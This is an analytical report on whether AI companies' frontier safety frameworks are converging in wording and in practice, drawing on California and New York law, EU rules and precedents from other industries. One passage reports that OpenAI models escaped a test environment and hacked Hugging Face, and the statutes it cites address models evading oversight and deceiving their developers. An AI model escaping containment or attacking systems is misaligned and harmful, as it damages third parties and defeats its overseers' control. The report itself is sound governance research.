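# Judging convergence among AI safety frameworks: what companies write and what they do

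## Safety frameworks, the practice they promise, and what convergence means

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do about the results. These are risks such as help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and models that escape their developer's control. The central promise in most frameworks is that if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, the developer will put stronger safeguards in place or hold the model back until it can.

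Anthropic published the first such document in September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The idea came partly from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In the essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one of the people who worked on it with METR recalls the reasoning. If a company has declared in advance that a model with ability X is unsafe without protection Y, it has a strong reason to get Y ready before X arrives.

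Other developers followed, and the frameworks have become quite similar. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The similarity might mean that the companies now handle danger in similar ways, or only that their policy teams have read one another's work.

### One invented model, from test to publication

Suppose a developer is training a model called Heron. Under the developer's framework, a model crosses the biological weapons threshold if it could "substantially help" a person with a biology degree produce a known pathogen.

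Testing starts before training ends. Staff ask Heron virology exam questions and have it troubleshoot laboratory procedures. They also run a trial in which forty biology graduates each write a plan for growing a harmless stand-in organism, twenty with Heron and twenty with only a search engine. Graders pass eleven plans from the first group and five from the second. The testers try to use a version of Heron without refusal training, because a model that refuses to answer gets the same score as one that can't. Real developers have this problem too. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, points out that this is a choice about whether to risk overrating or underrating a model, and that OpenAI's document doesn't distinguish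 it from a technical finding.

The developer then has to decide whether eleven against five is "substantial", and the framework contains no number that would settle it. The developer can conclude that Heron has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that the evidence does not rule it out. Two careful companies could reach different conclusions from the same trial.

Suppose the developer cannot rule it out and treats the threshold as crossed. It trains Heron to refuse questions about dangerous pathogens and adds a filter, a separate program that scans conversations for misuse. It also moves the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) to better-protected servers, because anyone who stole them could remove the refusal training. It then pays specialists to attack these defences. If they get past the filter in two days, management has to decide whether to fix it before release,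 release Heron only to a few vetted customers, or release it as planned. If the company postpones the release and attributes this to its framework, that is a framework-attributed delay. The company may already be using Heron internally to write code, which a framework may or may not cover.

The last step is publication. The developer posts a system card on release day to report the tests and safeguards. Some developers also publish a periodic risk report, in which they argue how large the danger from all their models is and why. These documents are most of the evidence outsiders have. Outsiders do not see the tests that staff dropped, the argument over the word "substantially", or a delay that nobody announced.

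OpenAI took a model through much of this sequence in public in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that it did. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person directing each step. Astra was the first model to which OpenAI gave that designation, which called for stronger safeguards under its framework.

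### The main frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. xAI released a draft the same month and replaced it with a fuller Risk Management Framework in August 2025.

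The frameworks use different terms and criteria. OpenAI grades abilities as "High" or "Critical", and Google DeepMind writes of "Critical Capability Levels". Meta started from outcomes, asking whether a model would uniquely enable a particular catastrophe. xAI's 2025 text relied more than the others on scores on named benchmarks. When two companies each say that a model has crossed a threshold, they are therefore not making the same claim, even if both thresholds concern biology.

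The dates cluster in early 2025 because of a deadline agreed at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including all five developers above, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there and undertook to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework was to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and to explain how the company would stay below them. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They agreed to disclose how they carried out the commitments, except where disclosure would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. The commitments were voluntary and named no penalty. They also let each company choose its own thresholds, which largely explains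 why the frameworks share a structure but differ in the details.

These frameworks keep changing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the company's original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, is organised differently, with main chapters on recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety work, risk reports with provision for external review, and governance. The AI Safety Levels, the graded sets of protections that structured the earlier policy, appear only as notes in an appendix. GovAI welcomed the risk reports and the roadmap but noted that both still rely largely on self-reporting, and worried that other companies would treat the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.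 In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

### The laws that rest on these texts

For about two years, a company that ignored its own safety framework risked only embarrassment. California changed that with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) uses its title phrase to describe the thinking behind the law. Companies hold most of the expertise, so they design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and public bodies get the means to check it.

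The law covers any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, contains the central duty in one line: such a developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework. It must describe in that framework how it approaches ten matters:

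- taking up national and international standards and industry best practice
- defining thresholds and assessing models against them
- applying mitigations on the strength of those assessments
- reviewing the assessments and mitigations before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house
- using third parties to assess risks and mitigations
- updating the framework
- securing the weights of unreleased models
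- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- internal governance that makes sure all this happens
- managing the risks of using its own models internally, including a model that gets around oversight

The developer must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. A system card is enough if it has the required contents. The state's Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to comply with its own framework and making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless it made those statements reasonably and in good faith.

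New York's RAISE Act copies most of this, often word for word, with some differences. Under the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the ten matters, while a Californian developer need only describe how it "approaches" them. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million after a first violation. Large developers must also file a statement of their ownership and contacts with a new state office and share that office's costs.

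The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, turns those duties into steps, including writing a safety and security framework. Signing is voluntary. A provider that signs gains a presumption of compliance with the Act, as Martino Lena explains, but the Code lets providers define much of what counts as relevant or as adequate justification. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.

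The most important feature of each regime for comparing companies is what developers must publish and what they may instead send to a regulator in confidence.

| Rules | What the public gets | What goes only to the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The framework; any material change, with reasons, within 30 days; with each new model, summaries of the risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside testers' involvement | Summaries of risk assessments on internal use, normally every three months; reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days |
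| New York, RAISE Act | The same documents | The same summaries, on a schedule that the state office must accept if it is not quarterly; incident reports within 72 hours |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where assessing or reducing systemic risk requires publication | The framework and model reports themselves; reports of serious incidents |

Both American laws also let developers redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages, as long as they describe and justify the redactions. Both states will publish yearly summaries of incidents, but these will be anonymised and aggregated, so nobody will be able to use them to compare companies. The confidential column matters most for internal use, because developers generally use their newest models in-house before anyone outside can try them, and the public may learn little about that period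 beyond what the companies volunteer.

As of early December 2026, the three regimes are at different stages. SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and the first yearly digests are due in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Registration opened in November, and a week later the state's Attorney General, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the law, EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Illinois has passed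 a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

More legal change is likely. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft federal bill that would override state AI laws. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. California has also enacted two bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, that set up a state-recognised system of independent AI auditing, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). It is not yet clear how much of the frontier frameworks these audits will cover.

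In SB 53's first year, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law did not cover the incident. This is probably largely because of how the law defines a critical safety incident. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and other harm counts only if it is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. Deception by a model counts only when the model uses it to subvert its developer's controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Outside groups have also alleged violations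 of the law.

These laws make it harder to infer convergence from the frameworks' texts. Once a statute lists ten matters that every large developer must address, the frameworks will share ten topics whatever the companies think or do. A developer satisfies the item on third parties by describing its approach to outside testing, whether that means giving six independent teams full access or just consulting experts where appropriate. Because companies can be fined for breaking their promises, the duty to comply may also encourage vague promises, which are harder to break than precise ones. However, a developer that weakens its framework must now publish the change and justify it within 30 days, so the change is at least visible.

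### Similarity and convergence

Textual convergence means that frameworks come to contain the same elements. Convergence in practice means that developers come to test, decide, protect and delay in similar ways. Substantive convergence is textual convergence matched by convergence in practice, and it is what people usually hope for when they remark on how alike the frameworks have become.

The most important words in these definitions are "over time." Two developers' frameworks show textual convergence if, for example, they share four of ten elements in 2024 and nine of ten in 2026. A reader who has only the 2026 versions cannot tell whether the two documents grew more alike, started out similar, or were even closer a year before. Similarly, if both developers run trials with human novices in 2026, their conduct has converged on that point only if one of them used to do something else, such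 as relying on multiple-choice questions. A claim of convergence therefore needs evidence from at least two dates, with the same developers judged by the same criteria at both. Meta and xAI had no published frameworks before 2025, so an average that adds them partway through will shift even if no company changes anything.

Practice at the earlier date is often hard to establish. Developers published much less about their testing in 2023 than they do now, so an apparent change in practice may be a change in disclosure. For example, a company that starts describing how it secures its model weights in 2026 may have had those protections for years.

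Frameworks can also converge without improving. They would converge if every developer dropped its promise to halt at a threshold, which is roughly what GovAI fears might follow from Anthropic's revision. Practices can converge for reasons unrelated to the frameworks, because developers hire the same testing firms, recruit one another's staff, answer to the same regulators and sell to customers with the same worries. Convergence is substantive only if practices become more alike in the same areas as the frameworks. If all the frameworks now promise outside testing, for example, the question is whether outside testers' access has become comparable across the companies.

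Safety frameworks can also become more alike without changing what companies do. Sociologists call it ceremonial adoption when an organisation adopts a policy for legitimacy but changes little in practice, and they call the gap between policy and practice decoupling. Practices can also converge before the frameworks do, when companies copy a useful safeguard from each other long before anyone writes it into a policy.

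Practice leaves several kinds of public trace, and they are not equally good evidence:

- Threshold decisions, with the test results behind them. They show how each developer turns ambiguous findings into a verdict, though the thresholds themselves differ from company to company.
- Safeguard reports and risk reports, which describe what a developer did once it had reached a verdict. They deserve more trust when an outside reviewer has seen the underlying material.
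- Delayed, paused and restricted releases. Holding back a product costs money, so a delay is hard to fake as a sign of seriousness, but companies also delay for commercial and technical reasons and may give the framework the credit.
- Alleged breaches, where somebody sets a specific promise beside a specific act. An allegation is not a finding, and it is easiest to make against a company that promised something precise.
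- Scorecards, in which outside organisations grade developers on their conduct. The graders work largely from the documents that the companies publish, so a low grade can mean poor practice or merely a quiet company.

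## Why written policies and conduct come apart, and what older industries show

Organisations published policies that their staff did not follow long before AI companies existed, and by the late 1970s sociologists had a theory of why, developed with mostly schools and hospitals in mind. The theory explains how safety frameworks could become similar while companies' conduct continued to vary, but it doesn't establish whether that has happened. The record of industries and governments that signed up to common rules, and whose conduct outsiders then measured, is a better guide to how such promises tend to turn out.

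### Formal structure and daily work

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, distinguished an organisation's formal structure (its departments, job titles, programmes and stated policies) from its daily work. They proposed that organisations adopt many structures because the surrounding society considers them proper, a practice known as ceremonial adoption. Most theorists of the time assumed that formal structure exists to coordinate the work, but researchers kept finding organisations that broke their own rules and never carried out their own decisions. A factory without a safety department, for example, looks negligent to insurers, courts and its own workers, whether or not such a department would prevent any accidents. Companies also commission economic analyses that perhaps nobody reads or believes. The analyses still reassure investors, and if the plan fails, managers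 can use them to show that they followed a prudent procedure.

Following a ceremonial policy to the letter would often get in the way of the work, because the policy is general and the work is specific. Checking whether anyone followed it would produce a record of failure. Organisations therefore decouple the policy from the work. Managers leave the work to professionals and don't look closely. They state goals vaguely, or they count activity instead of results. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals treat patients and try to ignore information on how many they cure. Inspections continue as a ritual. Outsiders often cooperate, since an accrediting agency or a board of trustees also finds it easier to accept a credential than to check the work itself.

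Meyer and Rowan concluded that organisations in the same industry tend to have similar formal structures but may differ a good deal in practice. If they are right, similar safety frameworks are weak evidence that AI companies act similarly, because the companies would quite likely write similar frameworks whether or not they did.

They thought some organisations were more prone to this than others. When buyers can easily judge the product, as with a car, an organisation that neglects the work soon loses them. When the product is hard to judge, as with schooling or research, confidence in the organisation depends much more on appearances. A frontier model belongs in both groups. A customer can find out in an afternoon whether it writes good code, but almost nobody outside the company can judge how much it would help someone grow a pathogen. Under this theory, we would expect a company to manage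 its work on coding closely and to follow its written policies less closely in its work on pathogen risk.

A gap between policy and conduct is not necessarily fraud. People who have publicly committed themselves to a policy often work hard behind the scenes to get good results, and Meyer and Rowan declined to say whether loosely connected organisations are less effective in the long run. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Companies under identical pressures departed from their policies in different ways and for different reasons. Some managers did so deliberately, in situations where outsiders knew much less than they did. In other companies the gap emerged as managers in different places tried to satisfy conflicting demands. A gap between an AI developer's framework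 and its conduct may therefore be unplanned, but it leaves the public just as exposed.

### Three pressures that make organisations alike

In *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000), DiMaggio and Powell described three pressures that make organisations in the same field alike. Coercive pressure comes from governments and anyone else an organisation depends on. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to imitate one another, and they expected it to be strongest where goals are ambiguous and nobody is sure which methods work. Normative pressure comes from the professions, as people with the same training and contacts carry the same ideas of good practice from one employer to the next.

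Safety frameworks have been exposed to all three pressures. California's list of ten matters is coercive, and the deadline agreed in Seoul was a milder form of coercion. A company with nine months to write its first framework, in a field without settled methods, had good reason to borrow from Anthropic or OpenAI. METR, GovAI and the small circle of specialist testers work much like a young profession. Companies also influence the rules. Meyer and Rowan observed that powerful organisations try to build their own procedures into law and public expectation, and gave car makers as an example. The leading AI developers wrote frameworks first, and the states then made them compulsory.

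It matters which pressure made frameworks similar, because some pressures probably change what an organisation does more than others. Regulators tend to get what they can check, and imitators copy what they can see, which in both cases is often a document. The people who run the tests bring professional norms with them, so those norms have the best chance of changing the tests themselves. A reader of two similar frameworks can't tell which pressure was responsible. Nor does the similarity explain why the next company writes a framework. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, a review chapter, criticises many researchers for treating similarity as the cause of a practice's spread, when it is at most a possible result.

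### Two kinds of gap

Meyer and Rowan wrote about the gap between policy and practice. Share buybacks are an unusually clear example, since anyone can compare the number of shares a company promised to buy with the number it bought. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, large American corporations were under pressure to show that they kept their managers in check, and announcing a buyback programme was one way to do so. Westphal and Zajac, in *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, followed these programmes over six years and found that some companies bought the shares, while at others the plan remained largely symbolic.

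Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that a different gap, between means and ends, had become more common and more consequential. An organisation with this gap does what its policy requires, but doing so contributes little to its goal. They expected the gap where the link between an activity and its result is hard to see. They said it makes organisations more complicated internally, leads them to reform themselves perpetually, and diverts resources from their core goals into monitoring and evaluation. Anthropic's policy reached version 3.4 less than three years after the first version. The revisions might reflect learning or the perpetual reform that Bromley and Powell describe, and a list of versions is not enough to tell which.

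The invented model Heron illustrates how the two gaps differ for an observer. Its developer's framework promises that outside specialists will attack the safeguards before release and that the developer will fix what they find. If the developer skips this step, or hires the specialists a month after release, an observer who asks for the contract, the dates and the list of repairs will find out. If the developer keeps its promise, the specialists might spend three weeks finding forty ways past the filter, each within a single conversation, and the developer might close all forty. But because the filter reads one conversation at a time, a determined attacker could still get help by spreading harmless-looking questions over dozens of accounts, and an observer who checked the same records would find nothing wrong.

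To catch this failure, the observer would have to measure the result. The developer could repeat its trial with biology graduates, let them use the protected model through as many accounts as they like, and check whether they still do better than the group with a search engine. Few outsiders can run such a trial. Research on corporate responsibility has met the same difficulty, and *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) urges scholars to shift from studying whether companies carry out their programmes to studying how the programmes affect society and the environment.

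Closing the first gap can widen the second. The easiest way to hold a company to a promise is to make it rigid and checkable, but a rigid promise fits badly where nobody yet knows which measures work. Critics of strict triggers in safety frameworks make a similar argument about how those triggers affect threshold decisions.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and people who did not live near a plant barely distinguished between companies. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association launched Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used it to test whether an industry can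 govern itself by a shared code.

The programme shared several features with AI safety frameworks. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but they prescribed activities and left each company to decide what results to aim for. The pollution code required continuing reductions in waste but set no amount, so a company could in principle have met it by using less office paper. Each member assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

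Some scholars thought the three institutional pressures would be enough to make firms improve: embarrassment in front of other chief executives, new norms about a company's duty to its neighbours, and workshops where weaker firms could learn from better ones. Many economists expected firms to benefit from the good reputation without making the effort. King and Lenox also worried that a common code could act as a "smoke screen" by making companies look alike. Without one, companies respond to public pressure in slightly different ways, and those differences help outsiders tell which companies are serious.

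They tested this on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Federal law required plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals, so the figures existed for members and non-members alike, and from before the programme began. Adding up pounds would have treated an ounce of arsenic like an ounce of rubbing alcohol, so King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity:

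$$E_{it} = \sum_c w_c\, e_{cit}$$

Here $e_{cit}$ is the amount of chemical $c$ that plant $i$ released in year $t$, and $w_c$ is larger for more dangerous chemicals. They then estimated, for each narrow branch of the industry in each year, what a plant of a given size $s$ would normally emit:

$$E^*_{it} = \alpha + \beta_1 s_{it} + \beta_2 s_{it}^2$$

The standardized difference $E_{it} - E^*_{it}$ shows whether a plant is dirtier or cleaner than others of its kind. A firm's score is the average across its plants, and its improvement is the change in that score from one year to the next.

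Firms that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry were more likely to be members, as were large and well-known firms. Membership was therefore not evidence of good conduct, and some firms may have joined to shield themselves from criticism. After 1990 the industry as a whole cleaned up faster than before, but members continued to improve at about their old pace. In the main models they improved more slowly than non-members. A stricter model, which compares each firm with itself over time, showed no significant effect in either direction. That model relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so King and Lenox were cautious about saying that the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not helped. They also conceded that members might have reported their emissions more carefully and so appeared to pollute more at the start.

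Later researchers had longer records and better tools for separating the programme's effect from the effect of which firms chose to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied pollution in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, and Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*. After the programme made outside certification compulsory in 2005, researchers could also test whether audits changed anything. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) did so for pollution in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, and Li, Khanna and Vidovic did so for accidents in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*.

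| Study | Sample | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 3,278 plants, 1988–2001 | Membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 2,963 plants, 1988–2001 | Membership cut accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year (69.3%), or by 0.66 under a second method |
| Vidovic and colleagues | 821 plants, 1996–2010 | Certification had no discernible effect on emissions |
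| Li and colleagues | 1,136 plants, 1996–2010 | Certification had no significant effect on accidents |

In the first two rows, one programme seems to have made plants safer but more polluting over the same years. Both methods found a reduction in accidents, but their estimates differ more than fourfold, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. A plausible reason for the split between safety and pollution is that an explosion ruins the company's own plant and makes the news, while steady emissions mostly harm other people. If AI developers are similar, they will put more effort into the parts of their frameworks where failure would hurt them, such as theft of their model weights, than into the parts where it would hurt other people. A single verdict on whether a company "follows its framework" would hide this difference.

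Compulsory certification had no measurable average effect on either emissions or accidents, which should worry anyone who hopes that audits will settle the matter. The auditors certified management systems, so a plant could pass by having the right procedures, regardless of its emissions. Even honest audits of the procedures would not close that gap between means and ends. However, King explains in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that he came to think more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance and also draw on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

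The programme apparently did help the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical firm did less damage to other chemical firms after the industry created its self-regulatory body. Responsible Care still exists, and the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo third-party audits and that members have cut sulphur oxide emissions intensity by 39% since 2017. It gives no comparison group for those figures. In the period King and Lenox studied, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, and a member could have advertised its share of that cut as an achievement of the programme.

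### Shared accounting standards in East Asia

Accounting comes closer to the present legal position of AI frameworks, because companies must follow accounting standards and auditors check that they do. *Incentives versus standards* (Ball, Robin and Wu, 2003) examined Hong Kong, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. All four had drawn their standards from British, American and international ones, which accountants widely regarded as better than those of continental Europe and Japan. But the people preparing the accounts had little reason to be frank, because families and banks with inside knowledge controlled many of the companies and investors seldom sued.

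Ball and his colleagues tested how promptly companies report losses. A share price usually falls soon after a business loses value. The accounts are timely if reported income falls in the same year, and less timely if managers can spread the bad news over several years. The researchers measured how closely reported income followed share returns, especially in bad years, and compared the four countries with countries that had supposedly weaker rules. Reporting in the four was no better. Although they had adopted their standards from a different group of countries, their companies reported more like those in the countries with supposedly weaker rules.

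Holthausen (2003), in *Testing the Relative Power of Accounting Standards Versus Incentives*, accepted that the evidence was consistent with the view that incentives, enforcement and ownership affect what companies report, beyond the effect of the standards themselves. But he thought it problematic to interpret the results in terms of "quality". Prompt reporting of losses is a useful property in accounts, but using it as the measure of quality needs an argument. This problem is harder for people comparing AI developers' conduct, because they have nothing as uniform as a share price to check the companies' reports against.

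### Human rights treaties

Governments also sign commitments they may not keep. Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, studied 166 countries over nearly forty years, covering genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified treaties generally behaved better than countries that had not, but breaches were common. For torture, Hathaway wrote elsewhere that average practices hardly differed between countries inside and outside the 1987 convention. After controlling for other influences on a country's record, she found that ratification was sometimes associated with worse ratings than would otherwise be expected.

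Hathaway's explanation was that treaties both impose duties on a government and let it express a position. Where monitoring is weak, a government can get credit for expressing the position without fulfilling the duties, and that credit may even reduce pressure for real change. King and Lenox had suspected much the same of chemical companies.

Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks published the main methodological reply, *Measuring the Effects of Human Rights Treaties*, in 2003. They objected that the ratings depend on what monitors can learn. A country that ratifies may also open its prisons to visitors and its press to complaints, and its record can look worse because more abuse is visible. They also thought ratification was the wrong moment to look for an effect, since it is one step in a country's long process of adopting a norm. Hathaway defended her findings the same year. The objection about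 visibility also applies to AI, because a developer that publishes its failed tests and near misses will look worse than one that doesn't disclose them.

Later studies found that treaties do change conduct in some places. *Justice Lost* (2007) cites work by Beth Simmons that found hope for modest reform in democratising countries, and work by Eric Neumayer that found it in established democracies. *Justice Lost* itself examined the most repressive governments and found little sign that the treaties helped. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, writing in the *American Journal of Sociology* in 2005, described many ratifications as window dressing, but they also found that governments with more ties to international civil society behaved better, because campaigners could hold them to principles they had endorsed. On this account, a promise made for show can still become useful if somebody is free to quote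 it back at the government and the government has reason to care.

### Judging by the text and judging by conduct

A framework's text has advantages as evidence. It is public, so a reader can compare Google DeepMind's with xAI's on the same points, as the researchers who score framework texts do. Employees, customers and journalists can learn from it what to expect of a company, and notice when the company does something else. In California it is now legally binding. The text can also come before the practice, as the people behind the first frameworks hoped it would, so a reader who looked only at conduct in the first year could have missed its effect.

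The legal argument is the strongest of these, but it depends on someone being able to discover a breach. In *De- and Recoupling and Public Regulation*, de Bree and Stoopendaal (2018) noted that little was known about how well public regulators could detect decoupling. California's Attorney General cannot act on a breach without learning what happened inside the company.

One reason to judge companies by their conduct is that only conduct reduces risk. A policy describing a filter stops nobody until the filter works. Conduct is also usually harder to fake, since delaying a release means losing sales, while a careless company can promise a delay at almost no cost. But companies can stage an inspection as easily as they can write a policy, which is what Meyer and Rowan meant by ceremonial inspection. System cards and risk reports are company documents too, but they are better evidence than a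 framework when they make specific claims about past events, because an employee, an outside tester or a court could show those claims to be false.

The precedents mostly favour judging companies by their conduct. In chemicals, accounting and human rights, anyone who judged by whether a text had been adopted would have been wrong about a lot, and in chemicals they would have mistaken dirtier firms for the responsible ones. But the treaty studies suggest that the texts are worth having, and the accident figures from Responsible Care suggest that even a code without penalties can change behaviour where firms have their own reasons to follow it. It seems right to use the text to decide what to look for, and then to judge convergence by what the companies do.

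Somebody who trusts the texts more than this should change their mind if developers keep making nearly identical promises while their conduct differs as much as before. For example, two years after both promised outside testing, one company might still give testers a month with an unfiltered model while another gives them a few days with the public version. It would also be strong evidence against trusting the texts if a company openly broke a precise promise and regulators, customers and staff did not respond.

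Someone who dismisses the texts should change their mind if companies regularly follow them, including companies that had to change their conduct to do so. Meta and xAI are the most informative cases because they adopted frameworks late. If they began new kinds of testing soon after publication, it would be hard to attribute that to old habit, though a new law or a frightening test result might also explain it. Deleted promises provide another test. The main text of Anthropic's policy no longer requires the protections that belonged to its AI Safety Levels. If those protections now weaken, the written requirement was keeping them in place, and if they stay the same, something else was.

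## What studies of the framework texts can and cannot show

By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published a safety framework, and two teams of researchers have compared all twelve. The frameworks look very similar in one comparison, which recorded the elements they share, and quite different in the other, which graded how much each framework commits its company to do.

### Counting shared elements

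METR made the first comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In the December 2025 update, METR looked for nine elements in the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and of seven companies further from the frontier: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver and NVIDIA.

| Element | Policies that contain it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
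| Accountability, such as oversight by a board or third party | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that tries to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The total is 89 ticks out of a possible 108. Six companies (Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have all nine elements, and Cohere has the fewest, with four.

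The table is good evidence that the frameworks covered many of the same topics in December 2025. It is weaker evidence of convergence, which requires comparing two dates. METR's first edition, in August 2024, covered three policies, and all three used capability thresholds. By December 2025 nine of twelve did, so the share fell from 100% to 75% while the frameworks were supposedly becoming more alike. A comparison of the original three companies alone would show no change, since none had dropped its thresholds. The share fell because some of the companies that joined later wrote policies without them.

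### Grading the commitments

The second team graded the frameworks against 65 criteria it adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them and deciding how much risk is acceptable, reducing them, and governance. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% for an exemplary commitment, with fixed steps in between. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than loose wording such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the first grading, two others checked it for consistency, and the team published its reasons for every grade.

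If $s_{ij}$ is the grade of framework $i$ on criterion $j$, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion, the framework's overall score is a weighted average:

$$S_i = \sum_j w_j\, s_{ij}$$

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42 with 24%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low, but the researchers chose the criteria as an aspiration, and the older industries had decades to develop the practices on which the criteria are based. The researchers disclosed that their organisation had helped G42 write its framework.

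The team also worked out what a company would score if it copied the best existing commitment on every criterion:

$$C = \sum_j w_j \max_i s_{ij}$$

This composite scores 54%, three times the median and 20 points more than any real framework. The researchers present it as proof that companies could do much better by borrowing from one another. If all twelve frameworks made the same commitments, the composite would score no higher than any one of them, so the gap between it and the real frameworks also roughly measures how much they still differ. The gap probably overstates the difference somewhat, because taking the best of twelve grades on each criterion also favours the graders' most generous judgements.

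The gap is widest in governance, where the composite scores 75% and the median framework 20%. Only G42 described a dedicated management committee for risk, and only Anthropic had anything close to an executive risk officer. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best commitment came from a company outside the leading five. The researchers suggest that the leaders could learn from these companies, but also that companies whose models are not very capable may find it easier to make strong commitments because they are unlikely to have to act on them soon.

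The six companies whose frameworks contain all nine of METR's elements scored from 18% (Microsoft) to 34% (Anthropic) on the graded criteria. Most of the difference is therefore in how much they commit to on each element, which METR's count doesn't measure.

Vague wording is a large part of the problem. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on stating their capability thresholds in numbers. They used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining how much help would be meaningful. The researchers concluded that this vagueness makes it hard to predict what a company will decide, judge whether its planned response is adequate, or check afterwards whether it kept its commitments.

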